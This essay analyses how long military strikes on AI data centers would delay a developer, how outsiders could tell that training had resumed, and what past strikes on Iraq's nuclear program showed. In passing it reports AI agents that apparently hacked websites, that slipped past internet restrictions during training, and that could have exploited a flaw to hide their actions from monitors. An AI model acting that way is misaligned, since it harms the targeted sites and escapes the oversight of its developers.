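The setback also depends on when the milestone was due. If capacity doubles every seven months and the strike destroys 90 percent of it, the developer reaches the capacity it had planned for a year after the strike 2.4 months late. The delay is longer if the milestone requires a certain amount of computing done over time, because the developer also loses the work the destroyed chips would have done before new ones arrived. In the first year, it completes only 53 percent of the computing it had planned, and it finishes the rest 3.6 months late.

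These lags hold only if new chips arrive as planned. If deliveries fell permanently to half the planned number, the lag in the second row would be 9.8 months after one year and 7.8 after two. It would never fall below seven months, because half of the planned growth always leaves the developer at least one doubling behind. The seven-month doubling time is also a worldwide figure, and a country under export controls or short of electricity might be growing much more slowly.

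### Why a lag in hardware is not a lag in capability

A developer that loses 90 percent of its chips keeps what it has learned about using them. According to CNAS, which relies on a 2024 estimate, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. If algorithms improve at that pace and hardware doubles every seven months, effective compute doubles every 3.7 months. The loss then puts the developer about 12 months behind at first, compared with 23 months if only hardware grew. After a year, the lag is 1.7 months.

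These figures are probably too low, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. They test ideas in small training runs. With a tenth of the hardware, they would have to choose between running these experiments and training the next large model. A six-month halt in algorithmic progress would by itself add 2.8 months to the lag.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth about one to two years. A developer that has just lost 90 percent of its chips has a tenth of its former computing power, so the rule gives a similar answer to the calculation with effective compute. But the post is about a lasting gap between the United States and China, while the gap after a strike narrows every month if chip deliveries continue.

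If a developer's existing models can do much of the work of AI research and it keeps their weights, it starts rebuilding with more research capability than it had when it first owned so few chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this concern about a plan to destroy the data centers of any state that broke an agreement on AI. The state might copy its weights and algorithmic insights elsewhere just before the attack, and so begin the race to rebuild with a decisive lead. The weights would be of little use without chips to run them, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

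### A model of the delay

A quantitative model from 2026 combines these effects. Its author set targets for the effective compute needed to reach two milestones, an AI that can automate AI research and a superintelligence. The forecast of the world's total computing power comes from the researcher Romeo Dean, and the author used Epoch AI's data to estimate how it is distributed. China starts with about 14 percent of the total, which falls to 9 percent by the date of the attack because the author expects tighter controls on its access to foreign chips. For algorithmic progress, the author used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which more computing power speeds up research. The 2026 model then estimates how much the attack delays each milestone.

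Destroying only a country's installed computing power, at levels of 50 to 90 percent, has very little effect on those dates because new capacity soon makes up for the loss, as in the table. Losing the supply of new chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but this effect fades once the country has installed most of the chips it needs. Losing both does not raise the peak much, but later attacks still cause a substantial delay. The delay is longest when the attacker also destroys 90 percent of new capacity every month, which would mean a continuing war.

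Overall, the author estimates a delay of one to five years. For attacks in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. Even a delay of several years would require destroying dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country, so these estimates provide very little support for striking one data center. The author concludes that a state determined to continue would eventually succeed, and that relying on such attacks to keep AI development frozen would be very risky.

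The defender's response can matter more than the size of the attack. In one version, the government gives the leading developer 90 percent of the surviving computing power, and 90 percent of everything built later, solely for AI research. That nearly cancels the delay from losing both installed chips and new supply. After some smaller attacks, the leading developer ends up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

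Suppose the leading developer has a quarter of the country's computing power (an invented figure) and uses 63 percent of its share for research, or about 16 percent of the national total. An attack destroys 80 percent of the country's computing power, and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of what is left. The developer then has 18 percent of the original total available for research, more than it used before the attack. In this example, the attack would have to destroy more than 82 percent of the country's computing power to leave the developer's research worse off. Everyone else would be left with almost nothing, including the businesses and government agencies that had been using the reassigned chips.

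### How far to trust it

The most doubtful assumption is that investment will continue. The author acknowledges that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for new data centers after an attack, and says the results apply to a government willing to make up the difference. Evidence from the Gulf is mixed, since the attacks seem to have slowed construction there without much affecting Amazon's plans elsewhere. Attacks across the United States or China could frighten investors far more, or persuade the government to spend whatever the military asked for.

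The estimate also depends on how much of AI progress comes from algorithms, and on how far researchers can improve them with few chips. The author expects AI to speed up AI research so much that even a badly damaged program can eventually reach its goal. If that feedback is weak, or needs many experiments to sustain it, the same attack would cause a longer delay. The model also treats each algorithmic improvement as equally useful at every scale, although a method that works in small experiments may fail in a large run.

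Handing over the chips would also take longer than in the model, where the government centralizes computing power in the same month as the attack. In practice, the government would have to deal with many owners, several kinds of chip and clusters with no fast links between them. If the transfer took six months, the developer would be short of computing power when the loss was greatest. But a government that expected an attack could make the legal and technical arrangements in advance.

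The model covers only the loss of computing power, not deaths among researchers, lost files or the possibility that the victim would negotiate instead of racing on. So the range of one to five years is better read as an estimate of how long a determined government would need to rebuild its computing power if it lost a given share of its chips than as a forecast of what would follow a war.

### What a voluntary pause can tell an attacker

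Developers sometimes delay training on purpose, which gives a rough comparison for the delay after a strike. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

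Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives a very different figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He reports that in the group's modeling, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. By that estimate, the pause is 14 to 21 times as long as the delay it causes.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Anthropic's next model may well arrive weeks late, which matters to a company whose competitors are close behind. Lifland's milestone is further off and depends on much more than one pretraining run. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff could keep running experiments and improving existing models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged a similar problem with his own proposal to limit pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training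 perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that one of the weaknesses he named is that the proposal does not account for advances elsewhere.

Growth in computing power also explains some of the gap. If effective compute doubles every 3.7 months, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 29 percent more of it. A run that would have taken 90 days then takes 70, and finishes 22 days late instead of 42. This assumes the developer can give the run its full share of the new chips and use the latest algorithms. Lifland does not break down his estimate this way, but the example shows how a developer can recover about half of a delay, even without counting its other research.

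RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, objects that Anthropic delayed one run and also moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. That move could slow the company for longer than the six-week pause, and a comparison based only on the pause would leave out that effect.

Restrictions that apply to every new model have a much larger effect. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and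 a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that even these delays are fairly short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

A long chip shortage would resemble these repeated waits more than Anthropic's single pause, because it would slow each round of research until the developer replaced its losses. However, all of these estimates and the 2026 model of attacks rely on models from the AI Futures Project. Their agreement that delays tend to be short is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups using different methods would be.

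An attack would also differ from a voluntary pause in ways that could make the setback longer or shorter. Anthropic chose the dates of its pause and could plan other work for its staff, while a developer whose data center had just burned down would have to move many of its engineers to recovery, which would lengthen the setback. But Anthropic was trying to be careful, and a developer under attack might shorten the setback by dropping safety work.

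The largest difference between a strike and a voluntary pause is what happens to the chips. Suppose the postponed run would have used a fifth of a developer's accelerators. During a pause, those accelerators can do other research, so the developer loses no computing power. If a strike destroys them, the developer loses as much computing in six weeks as the whole company did in 8.4 days before the strike. Over a year, it loses 73 days' worth. But if the company's planned capacity doubles every seven months, it will have more than tripled by the end of that year and could do the lost work in about 22 days.

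## Whether outsiders can see that training has resumed

A developer can restart an interrupted training run on chips it already owns or rents without building anything. The restart happens inside a building that was running before the attack and looks the same afterward. Outsiders can mostly see only construction or general activity, which is much better evidence that a site is working again than that a particular run is under way.

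### Rebuilding, as satellites show it

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts turn satellite pictures of a data center into an estimate of its computing power. They identify the type of cooling equipment on or beside the building, count the units and their fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then

power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

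where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. From the power and the kinds of chips the owner was buying about three months earlier, they estimate how many chips are inside. The method works because large cooling equipment is hard to hide, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out.

According to the specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Errors have been smaller in practice, and Epoch AI calculates that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 300 megawatts, the true figure would then be between 214 and 420 megawatts 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When the analysts mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was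 unrealistic for a building of that size.

An analyst who follows one site over time can avoid much of this error. If 24 identical chillers stood beside a hall before a strike and 18 stand there now, three-quarters of the cooling equipment is in place, whatever the capacity of each unit. But the count doesn't show whether all 18 are running.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study, finds that ordinary satellite photographs are better for following construction than operations. Very little changes on the outside once a data center is finished. Parked cars suggest that staff are there but don't show what the computers are doing. Rebuilding is also a late sign, because the owner may need months to lay foundations, put up steel and a roof, and install the cooling, while the training run could have restarted elsewhere within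 weeks.

To detect that restart, the attacker would also have to be watching the other site. Epoch AI's data covers a little under half of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Its analysts can miss sites below about 100 megawatts, which together may hold a lot of computing power. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside. An intelligence agency presumably has better satellites and more analysts, but rental agreements are often secret, so it too might not know who was using a site or how much of it they were using.

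### Heat and electricity

Heat and power use are better evidence that the computers are on. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a site has started operating. Some utilities also publish power figures. In May 2025, the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts at Colossus and had asked for another 150, according to FAS. Anyone measuring heat or power at a struck site when it restarted could tell within days that it was running again.

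Heat and electricity bills would not show whether a cluster is training a model or serving customers. The cluster may draw about as much power for either, so its heat and electricity bill would not necessarily change much when training resumes. A struck site that is warm again may only be serving customers. A second-by-second record of power use might distinguish the two, because the chips in a large training run tend to pause and resume together, but outsiders rarely have such a record.

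### Purchases, announcements and new models

An order for transformers or chillers shows that the owner intends to rebuild, possibly a year or more before the equipment arrives. It is not evidence about a training run that has moved to another site. Such orders may also be hard to notice. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networks at about $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so refitting a site with 300 megawatts of that equipment would cost about $8 billion. That is less than 4 percent of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026. A company of that size could buy the replacements without a visible jump in its quarterly accounts.

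Company statements can be prompt and exact, but they can also be wrong. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center at Ajman were complete. A satellite image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and FAS found that the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something different by "complete". FAS could check the claim by satellite because steel, unlike a training run, is visible from above.

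A new model is the most direct public evidence that a program has recovered, but it is usually the last to appear. The developer has to finish the run, test the model and decide to release it, which may take many months after training restarts. The model may not come from the interrupted run, since developers can instead improve an older model that survived. If a developer keeps its best model for its own researchers, outsiders won't have this evidence.

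Models sometimes leave traces on other people's computers. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the AI evaluator Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, so outsiders had perhaps noticed something before the company was ready to discuss it. Such traces may become rarer, because OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training its most advanced models in October 2026, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026).

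### Inside sources

A spy or an intercepted message could reveal which run has restarted and when, which the other evidence does not show. This information might arrive within days, but it would still need checking, because an engineer who knows that a large job has begun may not know whether it continues the old run or starts a new one. The attacker can also lose its sources because of the strike, as staff move to other sites and the victim starts looking for whoever helped the enemy.

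People who work at a data center may know little about what it is being used for. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that the services a data center supports may not be clear "from the outside or even inside". The outlet had earlier reported that Google executives worried they would not be able to tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud services. If a developer moved its training run to a rented cluster, a spy at the cloud company might see only heavy use by a customer, because the people who could identify the run would be at the developer.

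### How much silence is worth

With so many ways to miss a restart, an attacker that has heard nothing needs to decide how far to believe the silence. Suppose it starts at even odds that training has resumed, and that it never gets a false alarm. Let *D* be the chance that it would have noticed a restart. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence,

chance that training has resumed, given silence = 0.5 × (1 − *D*) ÷ [0.5 × (1 − *D*) + 0.5]

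If *D* is 40 percent, the answer is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5 percent. In 200 such cases, training resumes in 100, of which the attacker notices 40 and misses 60. It also hears nothing in the 100 cases where training has not resumed, so training has resumed in 60 of the 160 cases where it hears nothing. With a 90 percent chance of noticing, training has resumed in only 10 of the 110 cases where it hears nothing, or about 9 percent.

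An attacker's conclusion also depends on how likely it thought it was that training had resumed before it looked at the evidence. Two months after a strike, it might reasonably start with an estimate of 80 percent, because developers have strong reasons to keep recent backups and can often free chips by postponing other work.

| Chance of noticing a restart | After silence, starting from 50 percent | After silence, starting from 80 percent |
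|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 37.5 percent | 71 percent |
| 70 percent | 23 percent | 55 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 percent | 29 percent |

Further months without signs of training are informative only if each month brings a new chance of noticing them. If the attacker has an independent 40 percent chance each month of noticing that training has resumed, three months without a sign would lower the probability that it has resumed from 50 percent to about 18 percent. But the attacker might instead notice a restart immediately at four sites in ten and never at the other six. The probability would then fall to 37.5 percent after the first month and stay there however long the attacker waited.

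False alarms make both a report of a restart and the absence of one weaker evidence. Suppose the attacker detects 40 percent of restarts but also gets a mistaken report 10 percent of the time when training has not restarted. If the attacker initially thinks a restart is 50 percent likely, a report raises that probability to 80 percent, and the absence of a report lowers it only to 40 percent. All of these detection rates are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have published real ones.

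### OpenAI's pause as a test

OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 is a rough test of what outsiders notice. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in response, from September 20 to October 1. Condon's September 26 report relied on a company statement. Training had been running again for 22 days when OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23.

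No one outside the company appears to have published a report of noticing the restart before then. An outsider who took the silence to mean that training was still paused would have been wrong for three weeks.

Even with OpenAI's help, the length of the pause is a little uncertain. Condon writes that OpenAI decided to halt hours after making a separate disclosure on September 25. The dates would be consistent if OpenAI stopped the offending run on September 20 and its other runs several days later, but the wider pause would then have lasted about six days instead of eleven.

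An earlier pause was even harder to define. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a July incident in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in August smaller-scale training was continuing while the largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold. Anyone asking whether training had resumed would have needed to specify which training they meant. The same would apply after a strike, because a developer would probably restart small experiments long before its largest run.

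The September case is weak evidence about what a government could detect. The pause was short, few people had an urgent reason to watch for its end, and an intelligence service that noticed would hardly have announced it. OpenAI's buildings were undamaged, and it could keep using its chips for other things. A run that moves to an intact site after a strike would restart in much the same conditions, so the case is a useful comparison for it.

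### The missing baseline

An attacker that knew the exact day of the restart still could not calculate the setback without knowing when the program would otherwise have reached its milestone. Expert forecasts of such dates can move by more than a year in a few months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In about three months, one forecaster's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and another's moved by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported only a slight further change. In November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* again moved its forecasts much earlier. All the forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed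 down substantially. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Suppose an analyst expects a rival to reach a milestone in December 2029, and a strike then delays the rival by three months. New evidence unrelated to the strike shows that, without the strike, the rival would have reached the milestone in June 2028, so the analyst now expects September 2028. The new forecast is 15 months earlier than the old one, even though the strike caused a three-month delay.

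The analyst can avoid this absurd result by using the same up-to-date forecast to estimate both dates, with and without the strike, so that errors common to both mostly cancel. The 2026 model of attacks on computing power does this, but the setback it gives is only a calculation from the model's assumptions.

Outsiders can partly check an estimate of the delay by comparing the struck developer with its competitors. If the struck developer was usually a month ahead of a competitor and is now three months behind, a setback of about four months is a reasonable guess. But leads of that size also change for ordinary reasons, and the strike may have affected the competitor's progress too, since the competitor may have lost chips to the struck developer or gained its customers.

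A developer's internal records of how quickly its research is progressing would be the best evidence on the baseline, but the developer has good reason to keep them private. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published an assessment based on access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. So the public, and any government without a source inside the company, could read METR's conclusion but could not check much of the evidence for it.

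An attacker that misjudges its rival's pace could easily miss a setback. Suppose the attacker believes its rival has 12 months of work left, but the rival is moving twice as fast as the attacker thinks and needs only six. If a strike delays the rival by three months, it will finish in nine months, which is still three months earlier than the attacker expected without a strike.

### What the victim would want others to believe

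A developer or government that has been attacked can have reasons to make the damage look worse than it is. An attacker that thinks the program is crippled may not strike again. Exaggeration can also win sympathy abroad, support a claim for compensation or persuade a legislature to pay for rebuilding.

The victim may have equally good reasons to play down the damage. A company wants to keep its customers and investors. A government may want to show that attacks are futile, or to avoid looking weak to a third country. Their accounts can easily conflict. The company may announce that service is almost normal while the government describes a national disaster, without either lying about the part it chose to describe.

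They may also prefer to say very little. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy, which they call risky, in which the United States would try to discourage an attack by deliberately making the state of its AI development hard for an enemy to judge. An attacker that struck anyway would then have even less evidence of what it had achieved, and would be more likely to rely on its own fears or hopes.

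A company's statement is more believable when it goes against the company's interests or when the company could be punished for lying. Amazon had nothing obvious to gain by telling customers in September that it could not recover their data, so that admission is more believable than its early assurances that service would return in hours. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so its financial filings also deserve some trust. But a filing will probably describe lost revenue without identifying which training run has resumed.

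### False reassurance and a needless second strike

An attacker that sees a ruined site may wait while the rival finishes the training run elsewhere. It may also see chillers running at a repaired site and strike again for no benefit, because the site now only serves customers.

How sure an attacker should be before acting depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *S* be the cost of a needless strike and *L* the cost of doing nothing when training has in fact resumed. If a second strike would actually stop the run, then on these costs alone it is worthwhile only when

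chance that training has resumed > *S* ÷ (*S* + *L*)

If a needless strike is four times as bad as a missed restart, perhaps because the victim has nuclear weapons and might retaliate, the threshold is 80 percent. If the attacker thinks a missed restart is four times as bad, because it fears permanent domination, the threshold is only 20 percent. At that threshold, an attacker with a 40 percent chance of noticing a restart would strike again even if it noticed nothing, because the probability that training had resumed would still be 37.5 percent. With a 90 percent chance of noticing, the probability would fall to 9 percent and the same attacker would hold back. Better monitoring could therefore protect the victim as well as inform the attacker. The formula also overstates the case for a second strike by assuming that it would work. An attacker that doesn't know where the run has moved can't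 stop it by bombing the old site again.

The law of armed conflict is another reason not to rely on an old assessment. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, told The Intercept that whether an attacker may lawfully target a data center depends on the facts when the bomb hits, not on its past use. If a site trained a military model in March but by June serves only hospitals and shops, evidence from March would not justify bombing it in June.

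### What inspection could add

Inspectors inside a data center could check things that satellites can't, such as which jobs were running, how many chips each job was using and which checkpoint a run had started from. Inspections that began before the strike could also supply part of the missing baseline. The reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states might agree to be open about how much computing power they have, where it is and what it is doing. Developers would be most reluctant to reveal what it is doing, which is also what an attacker most needs to know.

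A simple duty to announce restarts would also help. Under a rule requiring notice within a day, outsiders would have learned on October 2, instead of October 23, that OpenAI had restarted, though they would still have had to take the company's word for it. According to Reuters, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. The pilot let them see much that outsiders could not, but only while their access lasted.

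Inspectors can also visit only the sites they know about. Suppose they would notice 90 percent of restarts at declared sites, while spies and satellites would notice 40 percent elsewhere. If a restart is equally likely in either place, the overall chance of noticing it is 65 percent. An analyst who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that training had resumed would lower that to 26 percent after seeing no sign of it, compared with 9 percent if inspectors could visit every site. FAS recommends satellite imagery as one layer of verification for future AI agreements, and it would help find large sites that a country had failed to declare.

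States would have to agree to most of this before a war. Iraq accepted inspectors after its defeat in 1991, but a nuclear-armed country that had lost one data center would be under much less pressure to admit anyone, least of all inspectors acting for the government that had bombed it. In September 2026, President Trump and China's President Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, Condon reports, though Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Sharing this information is a much smaller concession than letting a rival's inspectors read the job list at a training site.

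## How past estimates of nuclear setbacks compared with what was found later

Governments have estimated the delay after attacks on several nuclear programs, and in a few cases inspectors, defectors or captured records later showed what had happened to the program. Three of the four cases here come from Iraq, whose defeats in 1991 and 2003 gave outsiders access to its files and laboratories. A nuclear bomb can use either plutonium, which is made in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which can be made without one, so Iraq still had a way to continue after it lost its reactor.

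### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel claimed the raid had set Iraq's nuclear ambitions back at least a decade, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005).

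American agencies were more cautious. In *Implications of Israeli Attack on Iraq* (1981), written within a month of the raid, the CIA expected Iraq to need several years to rebuild its nuclear facilities, even if it found willing suppliers. The State Department's intelligence branch called the setback temporary and thought the raid might do more harm than good, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

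Two years later, the CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) reported that the raid had destroyed the containment vessel and the control room, but that many components below ground had suffered little or no damage. The agency thought France would need one to three years to rebuild the reactor. It also judged that Iraq could not produce material for a bomb before the 1990s without much more foreign help.

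That date was about right, but the CIA was wrong about how Iraq would try to build a bomb. It saw no identifiable weapons program and thought a bomb would depend critically on a reactor from abroad. Reiter reports that in September 1981 Saddam Hussein had already brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, to work on a secret weapons program. The program turned to enriching uranium and grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was a ruin. Ten years later, an analyst who looked only at the reactor would have concluded that Iraq had not recovered.

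### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

How long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends partly on how much plutonium Osirak could have produced, and estimates of that amount differed by a factor of eight. Reiter collects several and notes that even the most sophisticated, miniaturized bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kilograms |
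|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kilogram | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kilograms | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kilograms | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kilograms | 7.5 months |

These times assume that nobody would have stopped Iraq, which Reiter considers unlikely. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, and French technicians were always on site. The work would also have used far more fuel than normal research, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have cut it off. The reactor's faulty pipes would also have needed a $25 million repair. If Osirak was never going to produce a bomb, destroying it caused very little delay.

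Critics of the inspections pointed out that Iraq had shut inspectors out for several months in 1980, after an Iranian raid, and might do so again. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defense of the raid the best. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq into uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli figure. Iraq also hadn't solved several weapon design problems by 1991, and it would have faced these whether it used plutonium or uranium. Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 is consistent with a long delay, but it doesn't show that the raid was the cause.

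Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, argues instead in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* (2018) that the raid was worth far more than the time needed to rebuild. He accepts that destroying a reactor should delay a determined government by only a few years, but says that later events diverted Iraq's attention and resources, and that the 2003 war ended any prospect of a revival for decades.

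The raid can't be credited with all the years Iraq has since gone without a bomb, because the wars of 1991 and 2003 might have ended the program anyway. It made a lasting difference only if Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb before 1991. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official whom Reiter quotes, believes Iraq would have, and thinks the raid caused "just enough of a delay". A setback of a few years would then have had permanent effects, but it had almost none if Reiter is right about the inspectors.

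*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. *The Osirak Fallacy* (Betts, 2006) goes further. It found no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq at all and suggested that it may have sped up the program.

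These skeptics disagree about the starting point. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a bomb to December 1979, relying on the scientist Khidhir Hamza, whom several people accused of exaggerating. Fields quotes Braut-Hegghammer's description of the effort before the raid as "directionless and disorganized". So after 30 years, with the scientists' own accounts available, experts still disagreed about whether the raid had delayed the program or sped it up.

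### How a strike can speed a program up

A setback is negative when the victim reaches its goal earlier than it would have without the attack. This can happen if the attack persuades a half-hearted government to try much harder. Suppose a program has *W* years of work left at its present level of effort. A strike adds *L* years of work, and the government then makes progress *m* times as fast:

setback = (*W* + *L*)/*m* − *W*

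In an invented example, a strike adds 5 years of work to a program that had 20 years left. The government can cancel the delay by working 25 percent faster, and if it doubles its pace, it finishes in 12.5 years, which is 7.5 years sooner than if the strike had never happened. A program with 2 years left that loses another 2 would have to double its pace just to break even. This is why a strike on a slow, early program is the most likely to backfire, if the victim responds by taking the program seriously.

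Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011) suggests that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may give up after an attack because rebuilding is too expensive or it cannot find a supplier. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and has more people with an interest in continuing, so an attack may push it to finish a bomb it had not yet decided to build. In the formula, *m* falls below one for the first state, and *L* is small for the second.

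Iraq's nuclear staff grew more than seventeenfold after the raid on Osirak, but its progress can't have sped up by nearly that much, because new staff need training and enrichment was a harder problem. The raid also can't explain all the growth, since Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and had other reasons to want a bomb.

The leading AI developers have less room to increase their effort after a strike than Iraq had in 1981, because they already spend enormous sums and compete intensely. A government that had paid little attention to AI might be able to increase its effort a lot, and an attacker's damage estimate would not include that increase.

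### Iraq, 1991

In January 1991, a week into the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that precise bombing had put Saddam out of the business of building nuclear bombs for a long time. The American target list included only two nuclear-related sites when the war began, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors eventually found more than 20 sites involved in the program and described 16 of them as main facilities. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force, gives the same numbers.

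Planners added targets during the war but still missed important ones. In October 1991 a Pentagon spokesman said aircraft had not attacked the Furat site because planners thought it was a general industrial facility, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The New York Times had reported that Furat was making centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Senior officials blamed poor intelligence and bad weather.

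The inspectors had unusual powers, which Iraq had to accept as a condition of the ceasefire. According to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and David Kay, who led several of the inspection teams, the program had employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. It also had a factory for separating uranium with magnets, which put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Before the war, inspectors had visited only the sites Iraq declared and had missed nearly all of this.

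The bombing had destroyed or damaged many of the buildings. But the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that officials believed other key equipment and materials had survived and that Iraq was hiding them from the inspectors. Nearly all the scientists had survived too.

Even the inspectors had an incomplete picture for four years, until General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, defected in 1995. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fiber for more than 1,000 centrifuges, according to exportcontrols.info. It also admitted that many of its weapons teams had stayed together in other jobs.

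Bush's prediction still came true, because Iraq never built a bomb. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, attributes the end of Iraq's nuclear infrastructure to both the air strikes and the inspectors' work. The Air Power Survey concluded that bombing alone had done little more than inconvenience the program. The invasion force, the sanctions and years of inspections also contributed to the outcome, so an attacker could not treat it as evidence that bombing alone works.

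### Desert Fox, 1998

In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again for four days after it refused to cooperate fully with the inspectors. On the last day, Defense Secretary William Cohen warned that analysts were working from "very preliminary data" (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 1998). In early January, General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the strikes had delayed Iraq's ballistic missile program by one to two years (DVIDS, *Strikes Damaged More than Expected, Shelton Says*).

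General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, also became more optimistic about its effects, raising his estimate of the repair time from one year to two (Kozaryn 1999, *Zinni Says Saddam's "Shaken, Desperate"*). Further analysis had shown that some facilities were beyond repair and that the strikes had hit equipment Iraq could replace only from abroad. Zinni also rejected early reports that the bombs had hit empty buildings.

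A secret assessment the following month was less encouraging. CIA's *Iraq* (1999), written with military intelligence agencies and declassified in March 2026, also estimated that rebuilding the damaged missile facilities would take one to two years. But it judged that Iraq could restore its main missile program to its earlier level in less than a year by moving to other buildings and using spare equipment. Zinni had estimated only how long the facilities would be out of use, while the secret report also estimated how long the program would be set back.

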